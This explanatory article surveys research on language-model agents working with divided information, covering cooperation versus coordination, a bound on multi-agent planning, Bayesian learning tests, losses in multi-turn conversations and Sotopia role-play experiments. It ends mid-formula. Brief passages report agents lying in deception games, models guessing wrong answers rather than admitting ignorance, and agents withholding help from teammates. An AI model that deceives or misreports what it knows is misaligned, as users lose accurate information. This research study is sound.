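# How language-model agents cope with missing information, deception and cooperation in networks, and whether they can stand in for people

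## What the agents do not know, and why it matters

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An LLM agent is an LLM that pursues a goal over several steps by sending messages, making choices or using tools such as a search engine. Many uses of these agents put several of them in one setting, where each sees only part of the relevant information. This is called information asymmetry, which means that the parties know different things that affect the outcome.

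Some of the settings are simulated societies, in which agents play people. Researchers use them to model human behaviour, test the models' social skills and produce training conversations for chatbots, as Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) describe in *Is this the real life?*. Other settings are negotiations, such as a scene Zhou and colleagues use in which a person is selling an antique chair for $100 and the buyer has a private goal of paying $80. In others, the agents work as a team. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) describes systems that split programming and other jobs into sub-tasks and give the agents roles such as manager, searcher or analyst.

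In all of these, an agent "knows" a fact if it is in the agent's instructions, message history or tool results, or if the model learned it in training. An experimenter can therefore control fairly precisely what each agent knows, which is much harder with people.

### Three kinds of ignorance

In the textbook case of information asymmetry, the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not. The buyer can be ignorant of three things, which call for different remedies.

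One kind of missing information is a fact about the world, such as whether a car's gearbox is worn. An agent can lack such a fact even when it works alone. It can ask, look the answer up or inspect the car.

An agent may also not know what the other party knows. The seller may know nothing about the gearbox, in which case asking is a waste of time, or may assume the buyer has already read the service record and so never mention it. This uncertainty affects whom an agent asks and what it says. Experimenters can remove it by telling the agents who knows what. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) distributed 100 pieces of information among ten agents and gave them all a public directory of who held each piece, which real teams seldom have.

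The last is what the other party intends, such as whether a seller will tell the truth. More talk does not settle this, because it comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long report on how groups of AI agents can fail, points out that the problem hurts honest sellers too. The owner of a good car would like to reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot simply trust what the owner says, and the sale may fall through. In bargaining, too, a negotiator who does not know how much the other side values a deal must weigh asking for more against the risk of a refusal. Sometimes both sides ask for too much and lose a deal that would have suited them both.

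These distinctions affect what we should expect from better models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that failures among agents with the same goal will tend to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. It makes no such prediction for failures that come from conflicting interests, since a more capable negotiator still has a reason to hide the limit of what it will accept. There is also some evidence that LLM agents are worse at reasoning about other minds than about facts. *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a September 2025 survey, reports that agents can excel at coordination tasks that depend mainly on the environment and the rules, but that their ability to reason about other agents' mental states is still developing and under debate.

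### Trust, cooperation and coordination

An agent that cannot check another's intentions may have to act on trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who trusts someone to do something relies on them to be both competent and willing, and accepts some risk that they will fail. Past a certain point, the more a person monitors someone, the less they trust them.

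Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Annette Baier held that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Experiments on LLM agents have no good way to test for that difference, so they need a simpler definition, in which to trust is to accept a risk that depends on another's conduct. Trust in this sense can be observed when an agent hands over money, grants a loan or acts on a claim without checking it. An agent's statement that it trusts someone is a separate measure and may not match its behavior. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that social scientists disagree about whether different measures of human trust correlate.

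Much of the evidence makes sense only if we separate cooperation, which is willingness to help, from coordination, which is managing to act together. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012) drew this distinction for alliances between companies, which by some counts fail well over half the time. It argued that partners with perfectly aligned interests and the best intentions can still fail to divide the labour and fit their actions together. Most earlier scholars had blamed failed alliances on bad faith and conflicting interests.

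*CollabSim* (2026), a set of controlled experiments on groups of LLM agents, shows both failures. In one run, ten agents had to make and trade shapes. As the deadline approached, one agent called the team "active but fragmented", and another stopped trading and produced five types of shape by itself. The agents ended up working separately because they had no common plan, which is a coordination failure. In an investment game, the agents compared notes and understood each other well, but they chose to invest for themselves because they didn't want to risk a guaranteed private return on the group pot. That is a failure to cooperate, and it isn't clear that better communication would have helped.

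One often cannot tell from the score alone whether agents were unable to do the task or failed to help each other. Yadav and colleagues separated the two by automating one side of the exchange at a time. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, reached 95% of the best possible output when software answered every request for information on the agents' behalf, but only 15% when software made the requests and the agents just had to answer them. So these agents could do the work but mostly failed to help each other, although they lost nothing by helping and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue.

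### Two coins

A simple game illustrates what should count as failure when information is divided. Two agents each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and together they must say whether the coins match.

If the agents cannot talk, one that sees heads knows only that the other coin is heads half the time, so "match" and "no match" are each right half the time, however intelligent the agent is. If the first agent can send one truthful word, "heads" or "tails", the second knows both coins and can always give the right answer.

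A group's score can usefully be compared with the full-information baseline, which is the score of a single agent that has all the information the group holds. In the coin game the baseline is 100%, the most a pair can score. A pair that scores 50% before any message is sent has done nothing wrong. Once the agents can send a free and truthful message, any score below 100% is their own failure, because one of them did not send the message, did not read it or compared the coins wrongly.

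The same game can illustrate the other kinds of ignorance. If the second agent does not know that the first has seen a coin, it has no reason to ask. If the first agent may be trying to make the pair lose, its message is less reliable. Suppose it lies with probability *q*, which the second agent usually does not know either. If the second agent believes the message, it is right with probability 1 − *q*, and at *q* = ½ the message carries no information.

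### The central decision-maker bound

The ceiling in the coin game is a case of a general result, which Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved for networks of agents that pass messages forward without loops. Let *Y* be the right answer and *A* the network's final action. Let *S* be everything that enters the network from outside: the shared material, such as the user's request, and whatever individual agents find out privately, such as the result of a database search. A loss function ℓ(*A*, *Y*) measures how bad the action is. Write *V*(*S*; ℓ) for the lowest average loss that any decision rule can reach using *S*. Then, for every bounded loss function,

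E[ℓ(*A*, *Y*)] ≥ *V*(*S*; ℓ),

where E stands for the average. In words, a network of delegates cannot beat an ideal central decision-maker who sees the same evidence. The proof is short. A decision-maker who holds all of *S* could work out every message that the agents would send, roll the same dice where they act at random, and take the same final action. It can always match the network, then, and it may find something better.

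Ao and colleagues also show that, when probability forecasts are scored by their logarithm, the loss from passing on a message *M* instead of the full evidence *H* is I(*Y*; *H* | *M*), the information about the answer *Y* that the evidence adds to the message. This loss is one bit for an agent that has seen only its own coin, and it falls to zero once the agent receives its partner's one-word message.

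Adding a "critic" that rereads the same material cannot raise the best performance the agents can reach, but a new search or a test of the program code can. If a team of agents has more tools than the single agent it competes with, its higher score may therefore come entirely from the extra information rather than from teamwork. This is a problem for many published comparisons. Ao and colleagues argue that a fair test gives both sides the same evidence and the same room for messages.

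In their own experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% alone on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. A relay of two agents scored 41.2% and a relay of five 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing. But the later agents never saw the question, and in the three-agent version the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it. The results therefore show how much accuracy a bad handover can lose, but are weak evidence of how an ordinary team would do. When the agents in a three-stage relay passed on four probabilities instead of prose, accuracy on a subset of 50 questions rose from 58.1% to 75.2%, though the new format also let the first agent commit to an answer.

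A more important limit is that the theorem assumes a central decision-maker that uses the evidence perfectly, which real models do not do. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that a single model becomes less reliable as the text it must keep track of grows, so dividing the work among agents can help even though every handover loses something. They tested this on a task of reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. They measured the two effects separately and calculated that fresh agents taking five steps each should start to outperform a single agent at about 10 steps. The divided system did perform better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested.

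So a measured baseline is weaker than the ceiling in the theorem. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that received all the information with groups whose members had to talk to each other. The tasks were planning menus and allocating tasks, and the models' internal reasoning was switched off. The single agent usually won, sometimes by a wide margin. On menus with numerical data, GPT-4.1-mini earned 95% of the possible reward alone and 12% as a pair. GPT-5.1 earned 97% alone and 96% as a pair on the same menus, but 91% and 56% when the guests' preferences came as incomplete descriptions in words. Yet when allocating tasks with the help of calculation tools, Qwen3-30B, a small open model, earned 36% alone and 60% in a group of three. The single agent's plans broke the resource limits in 60% of cases and the group's in 8%, so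 the conversation probably gave the agents a chance to catch mistakes. This result is consistent with the theorem because a single model's score only estimates the ceiling, and the estimate is good for coins but poor for a weak model on a hard task.

### Stand-ins and delegates

Whether a high score is good depends on what the agent is for. A delegate acts for a person, its principal, and is judged by how well it serves that person. A stand-in takes a person's place in a study so that researchers can learn how people would behave.

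Someone who sends an agent to buy the antique chair wants the lowest price they can get, so an agent that haggles better than they would is a good delegate. A psychologist who wants to know how people haggle needs a stand-in, which should give in when people give in and walk away when people walk away. If it haggles better than people do, it is inaccurate. If pairs of human players got the coin game right only 90% of the time because some of them misheard, a pair of agents that scored 100% would be perfect delegates, but as stand-ins they would overstate human accuracy by ten percentage points.

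Performing poorly does not make an agent a good stand-in for people, since it can fail where people succeed, or fail as often but for different reasons. Matching the human average is not enough if people vary widely and the agents all behave alike. Claims that agents can stand in for people therefore need data from people, while claims that they can act as delegates, on people's behalf, often don't.

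### What each kind of study can show

Most published tests used models from 2024 to early 2026, and a failure rate from one of these tests applies only to the models tested. The design of the study matters just as much. Controlled comparisons keep the task fixed and change who sees what, for instance by having one model write every part or giving each character its own agent. They isolate the effect of divided information, but only on the tasks the researchers chose. Group tasks with a checkable answer, like the coin game, provide a baseline, and researchers can often tell from the transcripts where the information got lost.

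Games of deception add players with hostile intentions. Because the rules usually tell some players to lie, these games measure how well agents lie and detect lies, but they are poor evidence of whether an agent would lie unasked. Economic experiments are the natural test of whether agents can stand in for people, because researchers can compare the agents' choices with those of human players in the same game. But the best-known games are also likely to be in the models' training text. Experiments on networks can show how an error, or a habit of cooperating, spreads among agents that each see only their neighbours. Agents in real use face real tasks and stakes, but no experimenter controls who knows what, and often nobody knows the right answer.

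## Tests of a single agent that lacks information

It helps to know how well a single agent copes with missing information before blaming a group of agents for a bad result.

### Learning from evidence

The usual standard for learning from incomplete evidence is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after one has seen evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

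Suppose a travel agent thinks a new customer is equally likely to care mostly about price or speed. Price-minded customers choose a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one 80% of the time, and speed-minded customers do so 20% of the time. If the customer chooses the cheap flight, the probability that she is price-minded rises from 50% to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%. It would rise to 94% if her next choice were also the cheap flight, or return to 50% if it were the fast one.

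In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs a simplified version of this job. In each of five rounds, the researchers showed the model three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model recommended one to a simulated customer. The customer then revealed which flight it preferred. The 624 possible customers had different tastes but never stated them, so the model had to infer a customer's tastes from its choices. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights. They compared it with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, which is the best any system can be expected to do here. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

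| Who recommends | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round. Neither telling them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference. But people also fell far short of the ideal, and the larger models did slightly better than people. A model that has learned to follow Bayes' rule would therefore be a less accurate stand-in for a person, even though it would be a better delegate on this task.

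The ideal reasoner's guesses make better training material than the correct answers, even though they are often wrong in the early rounds. This is probably because the correct answer in round one depends on tastes that nobody could have known yet, whereas the ideal guess reflects what the evidence supports at that point. The skill also carried over to other tasks. Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% in recommending hotels, which it had not practised, and from 54% to 73% in a web shop with real products.

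When 500 real people took the customer's place, every system became less accurate, because people's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated. The untrained models started well but did not improve. Qiu and colleagues think these models were relying on general assumptions, such as that people like cheap flights. That is a good first guess, but an agent that never revises it will keep offering cheap flights to someone who wants a fast one.

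*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the two trained versions of Gemma to test whether a trained model holds beliefs and acts on them or only imitates the ideal reasoner's choices. The model trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses agreed with the ideal choice 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on correct answers. The researchers could read estimates of the customer's tastes from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the first. Transplanting the first model's estimates into the second made the second model's choices more Bayesian, though still less so than the first's. The model therefore seems to rely at least partly on something like beliefs.

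These are fairly small or old models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer ones on a different task, in which a single prompt contains all the evidence and states the cost of each kind of mistake. The model has to report a probability and, in a separate prompt, choose an action. Let *p* be the right probability and *q* the one the model reports. Let *a*(*p*) and *a*(*q*) be the best actions for each, and *a* the action that the model takes. If L is the expected loss, calculated with the right probability, then the cost of falling short of the best decision splits into two parts:

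L(*a*) − L(*a*(*p*)) = [L(*a*(*q*)) − L(*a*(*p*))] + [L(*a*) − L(*a*(*q*))].

The first bracket is the loss from a wrong belief, and the second is the loss from not acting on the reported belief. Suppose a doctor should treat a disease whenever its probability exceeds 20%, and the right probability is 30%. A model that reports 10% and advises against treatment makes the first kind of mistake. A model that reports 30% but still advises against treatment makes the second.

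With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in their beliefs or decisions on the simplest problems, where the evidence had one feature or none. They made some mistakes when it had three or five features, mostly in their beliefs. Counting some of these as mistakes may be unfair, because the prompt does not say how the features combine, and the losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers by another plausible rule. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had more trouble with decisions. Even when the prompt stated the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

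### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Real users often leave things out of a request and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts an agent's performance. They split the instructions for 600 tasks from standard tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. One task asks how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. An agent that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

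All 15 models did worse when the instructions came in pieces, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on school mathematics. Strong models, weak models and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, all lost about the same share of their scores. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

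The models had mostly become less reliable rather than less able. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times. The score near the top of the ten runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and build on their own mistakes. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies in which their assumptions could get mixed up with the user's requests.

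*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that Laban and colleagues revealed the pieces of each request in random order, which can make a sensible request confusing. This appears to be a misunderstanding. According to the 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the simulated user chose whichever piece best fitted the conversation.

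Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o lost 19 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's rank on ordinary tests does not reliably predict how well it will handle a conversation.

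*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts. Letting the model retrieve documents raised its scores, but it still did worse on average when the question came in pieces than when it came all at once.

### Asking or guessing

In these tests the agent could ask for missing information, and the simulated user could supply it. But nobody told the agent that the request was incomplete, and it often answered anyway. Laban and colleagues counted the best attempt in each conversation, so an early guess hurt the score only if the agent held on to it.

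Training can change the habit. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small models to put off answering during the middle of a conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on piecemeal instructions rose from 45% to 72%, and to 70% when it learned only from postponements it had written itself. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, reduced the loss by training a model to keep a short running summary of what it had learned. Both methods suggest that much of the loss comes from habit rather than lack of ability. But the simulated user in *Found in Conversation* never revises or withdraws anything it has said, so an agent that waits does well. Waiting could annoy a real person who has nothing more to add.

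Sometimes there is nobody to ask, and an agent that lacks a fact must either guess or admit that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

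The rate therefore leaves out the questions that the model got right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer, so the rate only approximates how often a model guesses.

In autumn 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, on an earlier version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, which works out at a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score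 of 54 because it was wrong on fewer than 5% of the questions, although by the same arithmetic it answered only about 59% correctly.

Which of the two is the better delegate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a team, a model that guesses has a further drawback, because the next agent may have no way to tell its guesses from its knowledge.

### Is hidden information the problem?

Hidden information cannot explain all of this, because the agent had been told everything by the end of Laban's conversations. In one variant, the user finished by repeating all the pieces in a single message, and GPT-4o scored 77%, up from 59% without the reminder. It scored 91% when it received the same pieces as a list with no conversation before them. It had the same facts in both cases, so the earlier conversation itself must have done some harm to account for the 14-point gap.

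Li and colleagues tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the loss. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the agent's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by less than 3 points on average, a small part of the loss, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involve calling software tools and fell by 13 on programming, where the earlier drafts were presumably useful. Among tasks marked simply right or wrong, the change turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures.

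The conversational format itself may also affect performance. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on reasoning tasks in an ordinary prompt, and substantially lower when the tasks were part of a dialogue. The gap was significant even for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In dialogue, the models sometimes gave an answer first and justified it afterwards. By contrast, Sun and colleagues recorded perfect scores on problems that involved real uncertainty but presented all the evidence in one place, so uncertainty alone does not make current models fail, at least in simple cases.

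Card games test reasoning about missing information only indirectly. A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards, and the main evidence about them is the opponent's bets, which may be meant to mislead. Suppose the opponent has a strong hand a third of the time and always bets on it, and also bets on a weak hand with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bet means a strong hand is 1/(1 + 2*b*). This is 1 if the opponent never bluffs, one half if it bluffs on half of its weak hands, and one third, the same as before the bet, if it always bluffs. A player who does this calculation perfectly will still lose money if it misjudges *b*. A bad result at poker may therefore reflect a poor reading of the opponent, or just bad cards, rather than an inability to reason about missing facts.

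### What a group could inherit from its members

Agents in a group learn most of what they need through conversation, so they are likely to suffer some of the same losses as a single agent that receives its instructions in pieces. They also share some of the single agent's habits. In *MT-PINGEVAL*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of agents often ended a dialogue early instead of checking their conclusion.

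But the weaknesses of individual agents can't fully explain why groups fail. In Laban's test, o3 kept 64% of its score when the instructions came in pieces. The o3 groups of Yadav and colleagues lost far more when the agents had to answer requests themselves, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. Those groups did almost perfectly when software answered the requests instead, which suggests that the agents could use information that arrived over time but failed to pass it on.

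Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. If a group scores a fifth or a third below a single agent that saw everything in one prompt, its members may have communicated badly, or each may have handled a long conversation badly. To separate the two causes, a study needs a second baseline, a single agent that receives all the group's facts in pieces over several messages.

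## One model writing every part against separate agents

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues studied how much worse a pair of agents does when information is divided between them. They compared omniscient simulation, in which one model has everybody's private information and writes all sides of a conversation, with separate-agent simulation, in which each character has its own model call containing only what that character would know.

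Researchers use both methods, often without saying which. Zhou and colleagues had to read the program code of a well-known simulated town of 25 characters to find out how it had produced its conversations. They learned that an early version had used something close to one model writing every part, and they recommend that studies report how much information their agents could see.

### Sotopia and the three modes

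The conversations take place in Sotopia, a text-based role-playing environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SOTOPIA*. It has 40 characters, each with a personality, a job and a secret, and 90 scenarios, such as sharing a blanket with a friend or selling a used car. Each character also has a private goal. Friends, relatives and partners can read each other's profiles apart from the secrets, acquaintances see only the public parts, and strangers see nothing. The two characters take turns to speak, gesture, act or do nothing, for at most 20 turns, and either may leave early. Afterwards a judge rates each character on seven scales, including believability and keeping secrets. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on the 0-to-10 scale for how far a character achieved its goal, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

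Each scenario ran in three modes. In the first, one model received both characters' profiles and goals and wrote the whole conversation as a script. In the second, two agents took turns, each with only its own character's information. The third mode, Mindreaders, also used two agents, but each could read the other's goal and secrets. The third mode makes the experiment informative because it removes the secrecy without changing anything else about the two-agent conversation.

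The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. Five pairs of characters played each of the 90 scenarios, which makes 450 conversations per model and mode. The average goal scores were:

| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Separate agents that see each other's secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writes the script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that scripts greatly overestimate how well LLMs achieve social goals in realistic conditions, and attribute this to information asymmetry. Their figures suggest that hidden information explains only part of the gap. Revealing the secrets recovered 0.50 of the 1.49 points between GPT-3.5's agents and its scripts (about 34%), and 0.81 of 0.91 points for Mixtral (about 89%). When the researchers removed everything about the characters except their names, the shares were 47%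 for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Mixtral.

The rest must come from other differences between the modes. A scriptwriter controls both characters and can make one of them give way. The agents' prompt also listed reasons for leaving a conversation, such as losing patience, while the scriptwriter's prompt did not. The third mode still involved some secrecy, because its prompt told each agent that nobody else could see its goal, so each agent knew the other's secrets but didn't know that the other knew its own.

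Nine graduate students also found scripts substantially more natural than separate-agent conversations, with 30 judgements for each comparison. In a scene in which two friends on a road trip are both too tired to drive, the scripted driver yawns, and her friend soon suggests finding a place to stop. The separate agents exchange long, considerate paragraphs that restate what the other has just said. Asking for short, casual replies helped GPT-4 in almost all cases but did not work reliably for other models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found repetition in *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry*, for which they ran GPT-4o mini agents on the Sotopia software. The average similarity between an agent's successive actions was 0.80, where 1 means identical.

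### The mutual friend and the second-hand sale

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at two tasks, one cooperative and one competitive.

In the cooperative task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In one example, each has a list of five friends, with their hobbies and employers, and only Jacob is on both lists. A character who cannot see the other list has a one in five chance of naming Jacob first and, going through the names in random order, would reach him on the third try on average. A model that writes both parts can see both lists. In its script, one stranger says he has come to meet new people and immediately asks, "do you know Jacob?" On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script and 39% of the way through a conversation between separate agents. Separate agents that could read both lists scored about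 as well as the scripts, so the missing information was the main obstacle in this task.

In the competitive task, a buyer and a seller haggle over a second-hand item, and each has a private target price. Agents that could read each other's targets still scored significantly worse than the scripts. Scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time and separate agents only 30% of the time, because the agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. It's not surprising that openness helped less in this task. The buyer of Sotopia's antique chair wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90, so no price gives both what they want, even if each knows the other's target. A model writing both parts, however, can decide that one of them will give way.

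### Training agents on scripts

Developers often train chatbots on conversations that a model has written, so it matters whether an agent can learn social skills from scripts. Zhou and colleagues wrote 269 new scenarios, had GPT-3.5 write every character's lines, and kept 1,252 usable conversations. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on these conversations, a step called fine-tuning. At each step the model had to write one character's next turn from that character's goal and the conversation so far, as it would when playing a separate agent.

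| | Separate agents | Separate agents trained on scripts | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal score, all scenarios | 6.95 | 7.93 | 8.44 |
| Goal score, mutual friend | 5.86 | 6.00 | 9.78 |
| Goal score, second-hand sale | 2.73 | 7.60 | 7.75 |
| Conversations that end in a sale | 30% | 93% | 94% |

(The published table appears to have the scores for the two tasks in the wrong cells. The order here is the one that fits the paper's text.)

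The training made the agents sell far more but hardly helped them find a friend. They had learned a habit that works only for a writer who already knows the answer. In one conversation, a trained agent asked about Chris, described him, then tried Demetrius, and never got to Jacob. An untrained agent with the same task found Jacob at once by listing all five names, although it had been told not to simply list them.

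Style was easier to learn. The trained agents used about 15 words per turn, close to the 17 that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues recorded for people in Sotopia. The student judges no longer showed a statistically significant preference for scripts (*p* = 0.07), though 30 judgements are too few to show that the agents' conversations are as natural as the scripts.

Later projects have trained agents on their own conversations. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings of such conversations as the training signal and collected human judgements as a check. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) has a single model play every part and learn by reinforcement over many turns, with GPT-5 as the judge in its evaluations. An agent that learns from a judge's ratings will learn whatever the judge rewards, though it doesn't pick up a scriptwriter's lucky guesses.

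### What a higher goal score means

In the sale task, the judge seems to have scored conversations mainly on whether they ended in a sale. If every conversation with a sale earned one fixed score and every conversation without a sale earned another, the figures for scripts and untrained agents would imply a score of about 8.2 for a sale and 0.4 for no sale. The trained agents, who made a sale in 93% of conversations, would then score 7.7, and they actually scored 7.6. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that how well anyone bargained had little effect on the score. Zhou and colleagues also think that the trained agents had become more agreeable rather than better at negotiating.

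Making a deal is not always a success. Let *s* be the least that the seller would accept and *b* the most that the buyer would pay. A sale at price *p* leaves both of them better off only if

*s* ≤ *p* ≤ *b*.

If *s* is greater than *b*, there is no such price and both should walk away. The sale task gives the characters target prices, not these limits, so it is impossible to tell whether 30% was too few sales or 94% too many. The experiment also cannot show whether the agents walked away about as often as people would, because no people took part in the conversations.

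Using GPT-4 as the judge is another weak point. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had people rate 200 Sotopia conversations and compared their ratings with GPT-4's. For characters played by models, the correlation was a fairly good 0.71 on goals but only 0.22 on keeping secrets. Where GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score. The conversations were between models, between people, or between a model and a person. None were scripts, so the check cannot show whether GPT-4 is biased towards the smoother style of a single author.

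Some evidence suggests that the separate agents' low scores reflect a real weakness. On the 20 scenarios that were hardest for GPT-4, it scored 4.85 when talking to a person, while people scored 5.95 when talking to GPT-4 and 6.15 when talking to each other. People haggled better. In one sale, GPT-4 opened with its target price of $454, so further bargaining could only cost it money, whereas a person in the same position opened at $400. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) found that the goal scores of agents with a simple memory declined over a series of episodes, while people kept doing well. But people also fell well short of a perfect score on the hard scenarios, so a simulation in which nearly everyone gets what they want is probably unrealistic.

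### Later models and later tests

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repeat of the experiment. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the 90 Sotopia scenarios with 50 new characters. It compared scripts and separate agents with a third system, in which each agent first guesses what its partner believes, wants, intends and feels, then drafts several replies and picks the best. The first row below shows goal scores given by a model. The second shows ratings by 22 people of a sample of conversations from three kinds of scenario.

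| | Separate agents | Agents that model their partner | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal score from a model (0 to 10) | 6.54 | 7.92 | 8.87 |
| Goal score from people (1 to 5) | 3.76 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Share of people's votes for best conversation | 23.5% | 36.0% | 40.5% |

GPT-4o's ratings of how well characters met their goals differed by more than two points between scripts and separate agents, but people's ratings barely differed. People preferred the scripts overall and found them more fluent and believable. This replication therefore supports the finding about naturalness but casts doubt on the one about goals, at least for the scenarios that people rated. The scripts also leaked private information. In one, a character mentions only "a personal situation", and the other replies that family comes first, although nobody has mentioned family. Both GPT-4o and people rated the partner-modelling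 agents best at keeping secrets. GPT-4o's high scores for these agents need some caution, since it also chose their replies.

A better test of realism compares both methods with conversations between real people. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*. They generated conversations between a distressed person and a counsellor, using either one model to write both sides or two separate agents, and compared them with 1,300 real chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the emotion in each turn. The person seeking help ended in a positive mood in 67% of the real chats, 61% of those written by one model and 20% of those written by two agents. The mood never changed in 44% of the two-agent conversations, compared with fewer than 1% of the real ones.

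The scripts are therefore more realistic than the separate agents in their final mood, but the first change from a negative to a positive mood typically came at the person's sixteenth turn, compared with the sixth in real chats. Separate agents don't always get stuck. In an older collection, two GPT-4 agents whose conversations started from real requests for help reached a positive ending 84% of the time, more often than people did. The result seems to depend at least as much on the instructions as on whether the information is divided.

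Gong and colleagues also measured whether the two speakers respond to each other. If *X*ₜ is the counsellor's approach at one point, such as asking a question or making a suggestion, and *Y*ₜ and *Y*ₜ₊₁ are the other person's levels of distress before and after it, the quantity is

I(*X*ₜ; *Y*ₜ₊₁ | *Y*ₜ),

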